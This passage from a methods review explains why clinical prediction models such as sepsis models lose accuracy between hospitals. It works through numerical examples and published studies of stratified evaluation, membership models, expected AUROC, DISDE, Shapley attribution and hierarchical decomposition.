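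For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors rarely test people in the middle of the night unless they are worried about them. Early morning tests are also more common among inpatients, which explains some but not all of the pattern.

This study looked at one test at a time and did not move a model between hospitals, so it does not measure how much performance a model would lose. It shows that a lot of local practice would remain in the data even if hospitals agreed perfectly on codes and units. If a model learned at hospital A that a 4 am test usually reflects a doctor's concern, it will overestimate the risk at hospital B, where staff draw everyone's blood at 4 am for the morning round.

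Rules about missing data can reintroduce the effects of hospitals' test-ordering habits. Researchers often keep only patients with enough recorded results, and these tend to be the sicker ones. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, those in poor health (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones. If two hospitals had different ordering habits, the same rule would select different kinds of patients at each.

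Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that removing all information about whether and when doctors ordered tests can make performance worse. They trained models to predict death in intensive care using patients admitted on weekdays, then tested them on weekend patients, for whom staff order tests differently. A model that learned to predict the timing and choice of tests along with survival did better than models that ignored them, on both weekday and weekend patients. But the weekend patients were in the same hospital, with the same laboratory and many of the same doctors, and ordering habits at another hospital could differ much more. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of ordering, because weekend patients may differ in how ill they are.

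## Stratified evaluation and adjustment for patient mix

If hospital B's patients are sicker than hospital A's, researchers can compare patients who are about equally ill and see how much of the performance drop remains. In this method, called stratified evaluation, they divide the patients at both hospitals into the same groups, or strata, and score the model separately in each. It needs little more data than an ordinary external validation, but it can only adjust for differences that both hospitals recorded.

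### Two strata at two hospitals

Suppose A and B sort patients by severity on arrival and measure the model's accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly.

| | Hospital A, share of patients / accuracy | Hospital B, share of patients / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 80% / 90% | 40% / 88% |
| High severity | 20% / 70% | 60% / 62% |
| All patients | 100% / 86.0% | 100% / 72.4% |

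Accuracy falls by 13.6 points overall, but by only 2 points among low-severity patients and 8 among high-severity ones. Much of the drop seems to occur because hospital B has three times the share of high-severity patients, who are harder to classify at both hospitals.

Researchers can divide the drop between patient mix and accuracy within strata by changing the mix first and the accuracy second. With B's mix and A's accuracies, the total would be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78.0%, so the mix accounts for 8.0 points of the drop and the lower accuracy within strata for 5.6. They could equally well change the accuracy first. With A's mix and B's accuracies, the total would be 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 62 = 82.8%, so accuracy accounts for 3.2 points and the mix for 10.4.

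The answers differ by 2.4 points because the extra loss among high-severity patients lowers overall performance more at a hospital that has more of them. Both orders are valid. If the model's performance within each stratum stayed the same, A would lose 8.0 points with B's mix of patients, and B would gain 10.4 points with A's mix. Methods based on Shapley values average over the orders, which gives 9.2 points, but this is a convention for splitting the overlap.

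### Patients who differ within a stratum

Each stratum could contain an easier and a harder group of patients that nobody recorded, so the remaining loss isn't necessarily due to B's care or data.

| Group | Accuracy at both hospitals | Share of stratum at A | Share of stratum at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, easier | 92% | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Low severity, harder | 80% | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| High severity, easier | 80% | 2/3 | 2/5 |
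| High severity, harder | 50% | 1/3 | 3/5 |

These groups reproduce every number in the first table. For example, accuracy among B's high-severity patients is 2/5 × 80 + 3/5 × 50 = 62%. The model is equally accurate at A and B for every kind of patient, so the whole 13.6-point drop is due to patient mix. An analyst with only the two recorded strata would still attribute 3.2 to 5.6 points of the drop to something other than patient mix, which is the case-mix adjustment fallacy described earlier.

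Averaging over the stratum could also hide a real loss of accuracy if B's high-severity patients were mostly of the easier kind. As with hospitals E and F, adding more patients would not correct the error.

### Adjusting for many variables

Stratifying by severity alone is easy, but ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 strata, many of them empty. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes summarising all the recorded differences with a membership model, a second model that predicts whether a patient comes from the development data or the validation data. Its inputs include at least the original model's inputs and the outcome. A membership AUROC near 0.5 means the two groups of patients are hard to tell apart, and one near 1 means they barely overlap.

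They tried this on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, which they developed on 1,295 primary care patients and tested on three other groups.

| | Development | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership AUROC | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Diagnostic AUROC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
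| Actual odds of a clot, relative to predicted odds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The patients in study 1 closely resembled the development patients, so Debray and colleagues conclude that it mainly tested whether the result was reproducible, and that only studies 2 and 3 tested whether the model would work for different patients. The diagnostic AUROC rose in both. In the thrombosis example described earlier, a model built on specialists' patients did worse in general practice, so a model built in general practice might do better on specialists' patients.

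However, a low membership AUROC provides little reassurance about a model's predictions. The predicted odds were much too high in study 1, where the patients were most similar to the development patients, and nearly right in study 2. A fall in the frequency of clots from 22% to 16% would by itself produce a membership AUROC of only 0.53, which is easy to overlook. In study 3, the actual odds were nearly twice the predicted odds, and Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors.

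A high membership AUROC doesn't mean that the model will perform worse either, because the patients may differ in ways that hardly affect its predictions. In the 14 stroke cohorts that de Winkel and colleagues studied, the cohort easiest to tell apart had a membership AUROC of 0.93, and the model scored 0.75 there, about its average. The Leeds cohort was among the hardest to tell apart, with a membership AUROC of 0.69, but the model scored only 0.66 there.

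A membership model can also provide weights for adjustment. In the two-hospital example, counting each low-severity patient at A as half a patient and each high-severity patient as three gives A the same mix as B, and the weighted accuracy is again 78.0%. With many variables, a patient whose characteristics are three times as common at B as at A counts three times. For this purpose, the membership model must leave out the outcome, or the weights would also remove differences in outcome risk. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a method for the AUROC based on such membership probabilities in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*.

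Weighting makes the result less precise. If A had 1,000 patients, the weighted sample would carry about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. If A had no patients of a kind common at B, weighting could not be used to estimate how well the model would have worked for them at A.

### The AUROC expected from patient mix alone

Another approach is to calculate how well the model should rank B's patients if its predictions were right. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmarks for this purpose. The analyst takes the predicted risk of each patient at B and draws an invented outcome from it, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the outcome in about 30% of draws. The AUROC for these invented outcomes, averaged over at least 100 rounds, is the expected AUROC. van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance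 measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, later derived a formula that makes the simulation unnecessary. The drop then has two parts:

AUROC at A − AUROC at B = (AUROC at A − expected AUROC at B) + (expected AUROC at B − AUROC at B)

The first part is the effect of recorded patient mix. The second is the remaining shortfall, which occurs because the predictions are not right for B's patients.

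Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested this benchmark on simulated patients, so they knew the true causes of any change in performance. In one simulation, the new patients were less varied, but the predictor's effect was unchanged. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the expected AUROC was also 0.88, which correctly attributes the whole drop to patient mix. In another, the new patients were more varied, but the predictor's effect was a third weaker. These changes cancelled out, and the AUROC stayed at 0.92. The expected AUROC was 0.96, so the benchmark revealed a loss of 0.04 that comparing only the observed AUROCs would have missed.

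They then developed a model to predict death after traumatic brain injury using data from one trial, where its AUROC was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other studies. Four of those studies show how much the explanation can vary.

| Study | Observed AUROC | Expected AUROC | Change due to recorded mix | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
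| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

The model's AUROC was almost the same in SLIN and HIT II, but for very different reasons. SLIN's patients were harder to rank. HIT II's patients should have been much easier to rank, but something other than patient mix lowered the AUROC by 0.08. When Nieboer and colleagues refitted the model to the HIT II patients, it still reached only 0.73, so new weights would recover at most about half of the shortfall. The three predictors (age, movement and the reaction of the pupils) seem to have been less informative in HIT II, but we cannot tell why from this calculation.

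The same reasoning counts against patient mix as the cause of the stroke model's failure in the IMASH trial. The model's AUROC was 0.77 in internal validation, and the expected AUROC given the recorded patient mix in IMASH was 0.78, so the mix should have made almost no difference. The observed AUROC was 0.52, and recorded mix cannot explain the gap between the expected and observed values. Patient mix better explains the model's lower AUROC in IHAST, a trial in which every patient arrived in fairly good condition. The expected AUROC there was 0.68, and the model scored 0.71.

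An expected AUROC also reflects how the inputs are related to each other, which a table of average patient characteristics does not show. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations with two predictors, each of which multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 per unit. When the correlation between the predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4, the AUROC rose from 0.639 to 0.676, although the average, spread and effect of each predictor stayed the same. If ρ is the correlation, b₁ and b₂ are the predictors' weights and each predictor has a variance of 1, then:

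variance of the risk score = b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂

When two predictors both raise the risk, a positive correlation between them puts more patients at the extremes, with both predictors high or both low, which makes patients easier to rank. If one predictor raises the risk and the other lowers it, a positive correlation makes patients harder to rank. Two hospitals could therefore have the same average age and blood pressure, and the model could still rank patients better at one because age and blood pressure are more strongly correlated there.

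The benchmark is calculated as if the predicted risks were correct, so it can mislead when they are not, as the hospitals from the first section show. At hospital D, which had few high-risk patients, the expected AUROC is correct and matches the observed value of 0.57. At hospital C, where sepsis was rarer, the predicted risks were far too high, and the expected AUROC is 0.67 although the observed one is still 0.70. An analyst would report that patient mix lowered the AUROC by 0.03 and that something else raised it by the same amount, when only the prevalence of sepsis had changed.

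*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains when to expect each pattern. Many prognostic models predict an outcome from its causes, so a change in patient mix is a change in the inputs, which alters the AUROC but not calibration, as at D. Many diagnostic models infer a disease from its effects, so a change in mix is a change in how common the disease is, which alters calibration but not the AUROC, as at C. A sepsis model typically uses both causes, such as age and chronic illness, and effects, such as fever and lactate, so neither pattern is likely to hold exactly.

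### One hospital, service by service

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a sepsis model called BIAlert separately for each part of the hospital where patients were. The data came from 203,755 patients at a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca between 2014 and 2018. A specialist sepsis team confirmed each case within hours of its detection, using the same criteria throughout. The researchers trained one model for the whole hospital and tested it on held-out patients.

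| Service | BIAlert AUROC (95% interval) | AUROC of qSOFA, a simple bedside score | Tested episodes with sepsis (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.975 (0.973–0.978) | 0.631 | 17% |
| Surgical wards | 0.945 (0.935–0.954) | 0.514 | 23% |
| Medical wards | 0.880 (0.869–0.891) | 0.539 | 36% |
| Intensive care | 0.857 (0.745–0.945) | 0.459 | 73% |

The AUROC was 0.118 lower in intensive care than in the emergency department, about the same as the drop between the invented hospitals A and B. The model, the sepsis criteria and the team applying them were the same in both settings. A hospital that tested BIAlert mainly on its intensive care patients could therefore see a large drop even if nothing else had changed.

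Borges-Sa and colleagues regard the results as a sign that the model is robust, since it did better than the simple scores everywhere. That is fair relative to those scores, but the model was trained on patients from all of these services, so the study provides little evidence of how it would perform at another hospital.

The last column is calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and precision (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis). The AUROC falls steadily as sepsis becomes more common, as it did for the first Epic model across nine hospitals, but with only four services, that order could easily arise by chance. By the same calculation, about 21% of all tested episodes involved sepsis, compared with 5.4% in the full cohort, so the test seems to have left out many episodes without sepsis. Leaving them out at random would not affect the AUROC, but leaving out patients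 with few measurements, for instance, could raise or lower it.

The AUROC for the whole hospital was 0.957, higher than in three of the four services. An overall AUROC also compares pairs of patients from different strata. Unlike accuracy, it is therefore not an average of the AUROCs in the strata, and the arithmetic of the two-hospital example does not apply to it. A model can score well on pairs from different strata just by giving higher risks to everyone in a service where sepsis is common.

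### Small strata and many comparisons

Dividing patients into strata leaves fewer in each. The wide intervals for BIAlert in intensive care suggest that the test there included only two or three dozen episodes without sepsis. The true AUROC could be as low as 0.75 or nearly as high as in the emergency department.

van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, simulated 40 centres with 200 patients each, about 15% of whom had the outcome. The measured AUROC of a centre varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The difference between two such centres would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so even a gap of 0.11 would not be clear evidence of a real difference.

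The proposed remedy is a multilevel model, which pulls each centre's estimate towards the overall average. This reduced the typical error from 0.047 to 0.028. But the model overestimated the lowest true AUROC, 0.664, by 0.051 on average, and underestimated the highest, 0.803, by 0.033. The method is useful for estimating performance in many small groups, but it makes the exceptional groups, which a search for causes may depend on, look more ordinary.

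The more strata researchers examine, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. If they run independent tests on ten strata with no real differences, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level. A result from a single stratum is more convincing if the researchers named that stratum before seeing the data.

Borges-Sa and colleagues also tested which of 61 measurements differed between septic and other episodes in each of nine services. They used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/61, the next smallest with 0.01/60 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This limits the chance of any false positive among the 61 tests to 1%. In the emergency department 58 measurements differed significantly, and in intensive care only 23 did. Lactate was the only one that differed significantly in all nine services.

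The correction protects against false positives, but it makes real differences easier to miss, especially in small groups. A measurement that is 0.3 standard deviations higher in patients with sepsis would easily pass the strictest threshold with 1,000 patients in each group, but would usually fail with 90. The contrast between 58 and 23 therefore partly reflects the number of patients, and researchers would have to compare the sizes of the differences to find out whether a measurement matters less in intensive care.

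Stratifying can also reveal a relationship that doesn't appear in the overall data. Levels of LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases, did not differ significantly between patients with and without sepsis across the whole hospital (p = 0.724), but they did in seven of the nine services. This can happen if sepsis raises LDH within each service but is less common in services whose patients have high LDH for other reasons.

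### Strata that the hospital itself shapes

Services are also hard to use as strata when comparing hospitals, because each hospital decides which patients go to which service. Borges-Sa and colleagues note that on non-emergency wards, sepsis more often develops during the stay than causes the admission.

Suppose hospitals G and H each have 600 mild, 200 moderate and 200 severe patients, and at both hospitals the model is 90% accurate for mild patients, 80% for moderate patients and 60% for severe patients. The only difference is that G treats moderate patients on the ward and H sends them to intensive care.

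| | Hospital G | Hospital H |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, patients / accuracy | 800 / 87.5% | 600 / 90% |
| Intensive care, patients / accuracy | 200 / 60% | 400 / 70% |
| All patients | 1,000 / 82% | 1,000 / 82% |

The model appears to work better at H in both services, although the patients and the model's accuracy for each kind of patient are the same. If an analyst changes the mix first, the adjustment produces a spurious loss of 5.5 points because H has more intensive care patients, offset by an equally spurious gain of 5.5 points from better accuracy.

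Other common choices have similar problems. A severity score calculated from laboratory results can depend on how many tests the hospital orders, and strata based on lactate leave out patients whose doctors did not order the test. Stratifying by treatment, such as early antibiotics, may also remove part of the difference in care that researchers want to find. Age and vital signs on arrival are safer because the hospital has had little chance to influence them, but they describe a patient's condition less completely.

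### When site and diagnosis nearly coincide

Stratifying by site can show whether a good result on pooled data reflects the disease at all. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization in Parkinson's Gait Classification*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of people walking on a pressure-sensitive walkway. They distinguished 65 people with Parkinson's disease from 68 without it using 159 measurements of each person's gait. No person appeared in both the training and test data, and the AUROC was 0.882.

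But one of the three sites had contributed only people with Parkinson's (49 of them), and another had contributed only controls (also 49). Only the third, in Seattle, had both, with 16 patients and 19 controls. Sifat and colleagues therefore built a baseline model whose only input was the site where the person had walked. Its AUROC was 0.955, higher than that of the gait model. Adding the gait measurements to a model that used site, age and sex did not improve its performance.

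The baseline did so well because ranking the sites by their share of patients correctly orders every pair of a patient and a control from different sites. Only 304 of the 65 × 68 = 4,420 possible pairs come from the same site, so the AUROC of 0.882 consists almost entirely of comparisons between people at different sites.

Within Seattle, the gait model had an AUROC of 0.668 (interval 0.477 to 0.836). A model trained on the other two sites and tested in Seattle had an AUROC of 0.576 (interval 0.375 to 0.770). Both intervals include 0.5, so gait may have predicted no better than chance, but the first also includes values that would be useful, and 35 people are too few to tell which is true.

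The gait measurements could also identify the site among people who all had Parkinson's, separating Seattle from the other site with an AUROC of 0.956. Sifat and colleagues cannot explain what made this possible. The sites used the same models of equipment and the same protocol, but their participants differed. Controls at the site without patients averaged 79 years old, and patients at the site without controls averaged 66. Age and sex alone distinguished patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.755.

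In another check, the researchers shuffled the diagnoses within each site and retrained the model. Only the labels in Seattle could change, because everyone at each of the other sites had the same diagnosis. The average AUROC was still 0.867, compared with 0.908 with the true labels under the same simplified procedure.

Hospital records rarely separate patients this completely, but a site-only baseline is easy to calculate for any pooled dataset. If sepsis affects 4% of patients at one hospital and 7% at another of the same size, using the hospital as the only predictor gives an AUROC of 0.57. At hospitals E and F, where the rates were 30% and 70%, it gives 0.70.

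## Statistical methods that divide a performance drop among causes

More general methods for dividing a performance drop are also based on the weighting that gave hospital A the same patient mix as B. They include DISDE, Shapley attribution and hierarchical decomposition.

All three methods need a fixed model, records with outcomes from both hospitals, and a measure of error that averages over individual patients, such as accuracy or the Brier score. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so none of the methods can directly divide the invented drop in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.74. They can divide the drop in the two-hospital accuracy example. Suppose that model's only input is severity, and it predicts sepsis for every high-severity patient and nobody else. Accuracy falls by 13.6 points, from 86.0% at hospital A, where 20% of patients are high-severity, to 72.4% at hospital B, where 60% are.

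### DISDE and the patients both hospitals share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that researchers can only compare outcomes at two hospitals for the kinds of patients that both treat. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), therefore uses a shared population, an artificial mix that gives most weight to patients who are common at both. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients with inputs x at A and B, the share in the mix is:

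s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example this gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for low severity and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 for high severity. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shared population is 64% low-severity and 36% high-severity. The drop then has three parts:

drop = (accuracy at A − A's accuracies on the shared mix) + (A's accuracies − B's accuracies, both on the shared mix) + (B's accuracies on the shared mix − accuracy at B)

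13.6 = (86.0 − 82.8) + (82.8 − 78.6) + (78.6 − 72.4) = 3.2 + 4.2 + 6.2

The first part, 3.2 points, comes from patients who are familiar from A but harder to classify. The second, 4.2 points, comes from outcomes that differ between A and B for patients with the same inputs. The third, 6.2 points, comes from less familiar patients, meaning those more common at B than in the shared mix. Here the high-severity patients contribute to both the first and third parts, and Cai and colleagues warn that the division between those two can be somewhat arbitrary. Adding them is often safer and gives 9.4 points for patient mix.

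When a model has dozens of inputs, DISDE estimates the weights:

1. Train a membership model on the inputs alone to estimate the probability π that each patient came from B.
2. Weight each patient at A by π and each patient at B by 1 − π, with a correction if one hospital supplied more patients.
3. Calculate the model's average error at each hospital with and without the weights.
4. Subtract these four averages in sequence to get the three parts, and repeat on resampled data to get confidence intervals.

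In the example, with equal numbers of patients from each hospital, π is 1/3 for low-severity patients and 3/4 for high-severity patients. After weighting, both hospitals have the same mix of 64% low-severity and 36% high-severity patients.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on American census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one test they left education out of the inputs, trained the model in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changed outcomes, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the two input terms together. When the researchers added education and retrained the model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone.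 DISDE attributed 17.2 points to unfamiliar people and almost nothing to the other terms.

These results are encouraging because the researchers had created the problems themselves and knew what to expect. But a correct result can still mislead. In the first test, an analyst who saw 6.3 points under "changed outcomes" might have concluded that Maryland's labour market worked differently, even though the real cause was a variable missing from the model.

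### Little overlap between hospitals

Suppose B is a transplant centre and A treats no transplant patients. The records then don't show how transplant patients would have done at A. DISDE counts any extra errors among them in its third part, whether the model fails because it never learned about transplants or because B treats these patients unusually. If the hospitals had no kinds of patients in common, the whole decomposition would be invalid.

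The problem affects other measures of outcome shift too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition breaks down when some inputs occur in only one of the two datasets, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows the problem in artificial data where only the inputs differed. One existing score for changed outcomes should have been zero but rose from 0.051 to 0.346 as the two groups' inputs diverged. The paper's own measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. Its tests used data on electricity markets, forest cover and images, so its value for hospital records is unclear.

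Hospital records make overlap hard to achieve because they contain so much local detail. In the Utah and Intermountain study, 45% of the detailed codes in Utah's data never appeared at Intermountain. A membership model given local codes may be able to identify the hospital for nearly every patient. If only 2% of patients had records that could have come from either hospital, the estimate of changed outcomes would be based on those patients alone. Grouping the codes restores some overlap, but differences between the patients within a group then look like changed outcomes.

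### Shapley attribution

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide a drop among a longer list of causes. The user has to supply a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. If age affects chronic illness and both affect the risk of death, the three mechanisms are the distribution of age, the frequency of chronic illness at each age, and the risk of death for each combination of age and illness.

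The method uses Lloyd Shapley's formula for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the mechanisms, and a coalition is a set of mechanisms that have changed from A's version to B's while the rest keep A's version.

1. For each mechanism, train one membership model on the variable and its direct causes, and another on the causes alone. Comparing their predictions gives each patient at A a weight for that mechanism.
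2. For each coalition, multiply the weights of its mechanisms and calculate the model's average error on the reweighted patients. The coalition's value is the change from the original error.
3. Add the mechanisms one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in error that each one causes.

share of a mechanism = average over all orders of [value with the mechanism added − value just before]

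The shares add up to the total drop, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero. A share can be negative if the change improved performance. Ten mechanisms produce 1,024 coalitions, so larger graphs require approximations.

The method assumes that the graph is right, that the data include every variable in it, and that the mechanisms change independently. Every kind of patient at B must also occur at A, and the weights can become very large when the two populations overlap poorly. DISDE avoids this by reweighting both hospitals' patients towards a shared population instead of reweighting A to match B.

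A wrong graph can produce a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose hospital C builds the crude two-group model from the first section, with correct risks for its own patients, and hospital A adopts it. The hospitals differ only in that sepsis is more common at A. The Brier score worsens from 0.042 to 0.136. If the graph has an arrow from sepsis to the flag, the method correctly attributes the whole increase of 0.094 to the frequency of sepsis. If the arrow points the other way, the method uses the same records but attributes 0.009 to a different share of flagged patients and 0.085 to a changed risk among patients with the same flag. Both answers add up to 0.094, so checking the sum does not reveal the wrong graph.

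Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a simple linear model. The performance drop is identical whether the input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input, but the correct attribution reverses between the two cases. They note that researchers generally cannot determine the causal direction from observational records alone.

An unrecorded common cause creates a similar problem. Suppose frailty raises both lactate and the risk of death, nobody records it, and B's patients are frailer. Both the distribution of lactate and the risk of death at a given lactate level would then differ between the hospitals. The method would divide the drop between these two mechanisms as if they had changed separately. One of its coalitions would combine the lactate levels of frail patients with the death rates of robust ones, a combination that no real hospital could have.

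Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, using the eICU database. They trained the model on four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Earlier models had lost little performance in this setting, so the researchers removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference. The method attributed 0.0108 of the 0.0366 increase in the Brier score, or 29.5%, to age. When they added more older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap shrank by 36.6%.

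They say this confirms that the attribution is valid. It shows that the method detected a change the researchers had made, but it doesn't establish that 29.5% was the right amount, because the South also had its own age differences and retraining produced a different model. A more direct check would have been to score the original model on Midwestern patients with and without the older people the researchers had removed.

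### Causal discovery in the eICU study

The graph for that experiment drew on *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022), so the percentages depend partly on that study's reliability. The study covered 70,126 stays at 179 American hospitals, but its hospital-to-hospital tests used only the ten with the most stays. The researchers trained a logistic regression at each of the ten on 14 inputs, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, and tested it at the others. The median change in AUROC was −0.018, and the middle half of the results ranged from −0.065 to +0.032.

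To look for reasons, they used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, which builds a graph from the relationships that remain when other variables are held fixed. Suppose kidney function differs between two hospitals, but patients of the same age have similar kidney function at both. The algorithm would connect the hospital to kidney function only through age. If no combination of recorded variables removes the difference, it draws a direct connection. In the resulting graph, the hospital was directly connected to age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. The remaining vital signs and laboratory measurements were connected to the hospital only through other variables.

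This narrows down where the hospitals' data differ, but it is weak evidence about why the models did worse. The graph does not include the models' errors, and Singh and colleagues found that the size of the difference between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the change in performance. They nevertheless suggest that shifts in race and clinical variables caused the poorer performance. Race was not an input to the models, so it could only have affected performance through its relationship with the inputs or with death.

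A direct connection also has several possible explanations. The models used each patient's worst values from the first 24 hours. A hospital that measures blood pressure every 15 minutes will tend to record more extreme values than one that measures it hourly, even if their patients are identical. The graph would connect the hospital to blood pressure whether the patients differed or only the frequency of measurement did.

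Fast Causal Inference allows for unrecorded causes, an advantage over methods that assume there are none, but it cannot identify them. Singh and colleagues list patient load, budgets and the local socioeconomic environment among the factors missing from eICU. They describe their graph as a compact summary of which variables are independent of each other, which seems the right way to read it. Using the graph to divide a performance drop among causes requires stronger assumptions than they made.

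### Hierarchical decomposition

Harvineet Singh, who worked on both the eICU study and the Shapley method, later helped develop an approach that doesn't need a complete causal graph. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the drop into broad terms, then dividing those terms among variables.

1. Separate the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses.
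2. Change the baseline variables from A's distribution to B's, then the other inputs given the baseline, then the outcome given all the inputs. Record the change in error at each step.
3. For the second and third changes, try changing only some of the variables and measure how closely this reproduces the effect of changing them all.
4. Use Shapley's formula to give each variable a share, with a confidence interval.

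The measure in step 3 resembles R², the share of variation that a statistical model explains:

value = 1 − average of (partial effect − full effect)² / average of (full effect)²

Suppose changing all the diagnoses lowers the model's accuracy by 2 points among younger patients and 10 among older ones, and the two groups are the same size. Changing only the heart disease codes lowers it by 1 and 9 points, so their value is 1 − 1/52 = 0.98. Changing only the kidney disease codes lowers it by 6 points in both groups, so their value is 1 − 16/52 = 0.69. A method based only on the average loss would rank the kidney codes higher because they reproduce that loss of 6 points exactly, even though the heart codes better explain which patients the loss affects.

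The approach still makes some causal assumptions. When it changes only some diagnoses, it assumes that the others follow from them as they did at hospital A. It also requires overlap between the hospitals, and it does not divide the baseline term among individual variables. Singh and colleagues stress that a variable's importance is relative to the other variables in the analysis.

The method was applied to a model that predicts readmission within 30 days at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. The model was 70% accurate for general patients but only 53% accurate for patients with heart failure. Each group had 3,750 records, with four demographic variables and 16 diagnoses. Most of the drop came from covariate shift. A simple comparison of averages found significant differences in nearly every variable, while the new method identified two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions,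 and mental or substance use disorders in remission. The confidence intervals were too wide to determine which contributed more.

Clinicians found the result plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. But they gave this explanation after seeing the result, which is weaker support than a prediction made in advance. The study also compared two groups of patients from one hospital. Both groups presumably shared much the same laboratory, software and coding rules, so the example does not test whether the method can separate patient mix from other differences between hospitals.

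Correctly identifying the variables behind a performance drop does not explain why those variables differ between hospitals. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain that the frequency of a diagnosis may differ because the patients differ or because staff document it differently. They suggest that retraining may suit the first problem and a change in hospital operations the second, but the decomposition could give the same result for both.

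### Different answers for the same drop

If the three methods had perfect estimates, they would divide the drop of 13.6 points between A and B as follows:

| Method | Patient mix | Outcome for given inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical decomposition | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Shapley attribution, arrow from severity to sepsis | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| DISDE | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The methods all attribute most of the drop to patient mix. Their remaining differences come from two conventions: the order in which the mix and the outcomes change, and DISDE's use of a shared population.

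Reversing the arrow in the Shapley graph changes the answer far more. The two mechanisms are now the frequency of sepsis and the severity of patients with and without it. Sepsis is nearly twice as common at B (42% compared with 22%), but its frequency is assigned only 0.1 points, because changing the frequency lowers accuracy in one order and raises accuracy by almost as much in the other. Severity is assigned the other 13.5 points. A hospital that followed this result would investigate how sepsis presents instead of the patient mix, which it would have investigated if it had used the first graph.

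The methods all use the same recorded inputs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation either. If each severity group contained the hidden easier and harder patients described earlier, the whole drop would be due to patient mix, but every row of the table would stay the same.

A fault in the data can also look like two separate changes. In the earlier example of a mapping error, B lost 40% of its lactate results although its patients and care were identical to A's. If a fifth of patients have sepsis, accuracy falls from 84.0% to 82.4%. A decomposition that changes the inputs first would attribute a 2.4-point gain to B's patient mix and a 4.0-point loss to changed outcomes. Jeanselme and colleagues explain that when hospitals change what they record and when, the data can show both a covariate shift and an outcome shift even if the patients and their risks stay the same.

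### Later methods and checks against known causes

*ShapShift* (2026) extends these methods by using Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions by subgroup, rather than changes in its performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the US Veterans Health Administration, takes a simpler approach. The researchers identified inputs that had changed noticeably or had strong effects, retrained the model without them and recalculated the decline over time. As in the ICD-10 experiment, however, retraining produces a different model.

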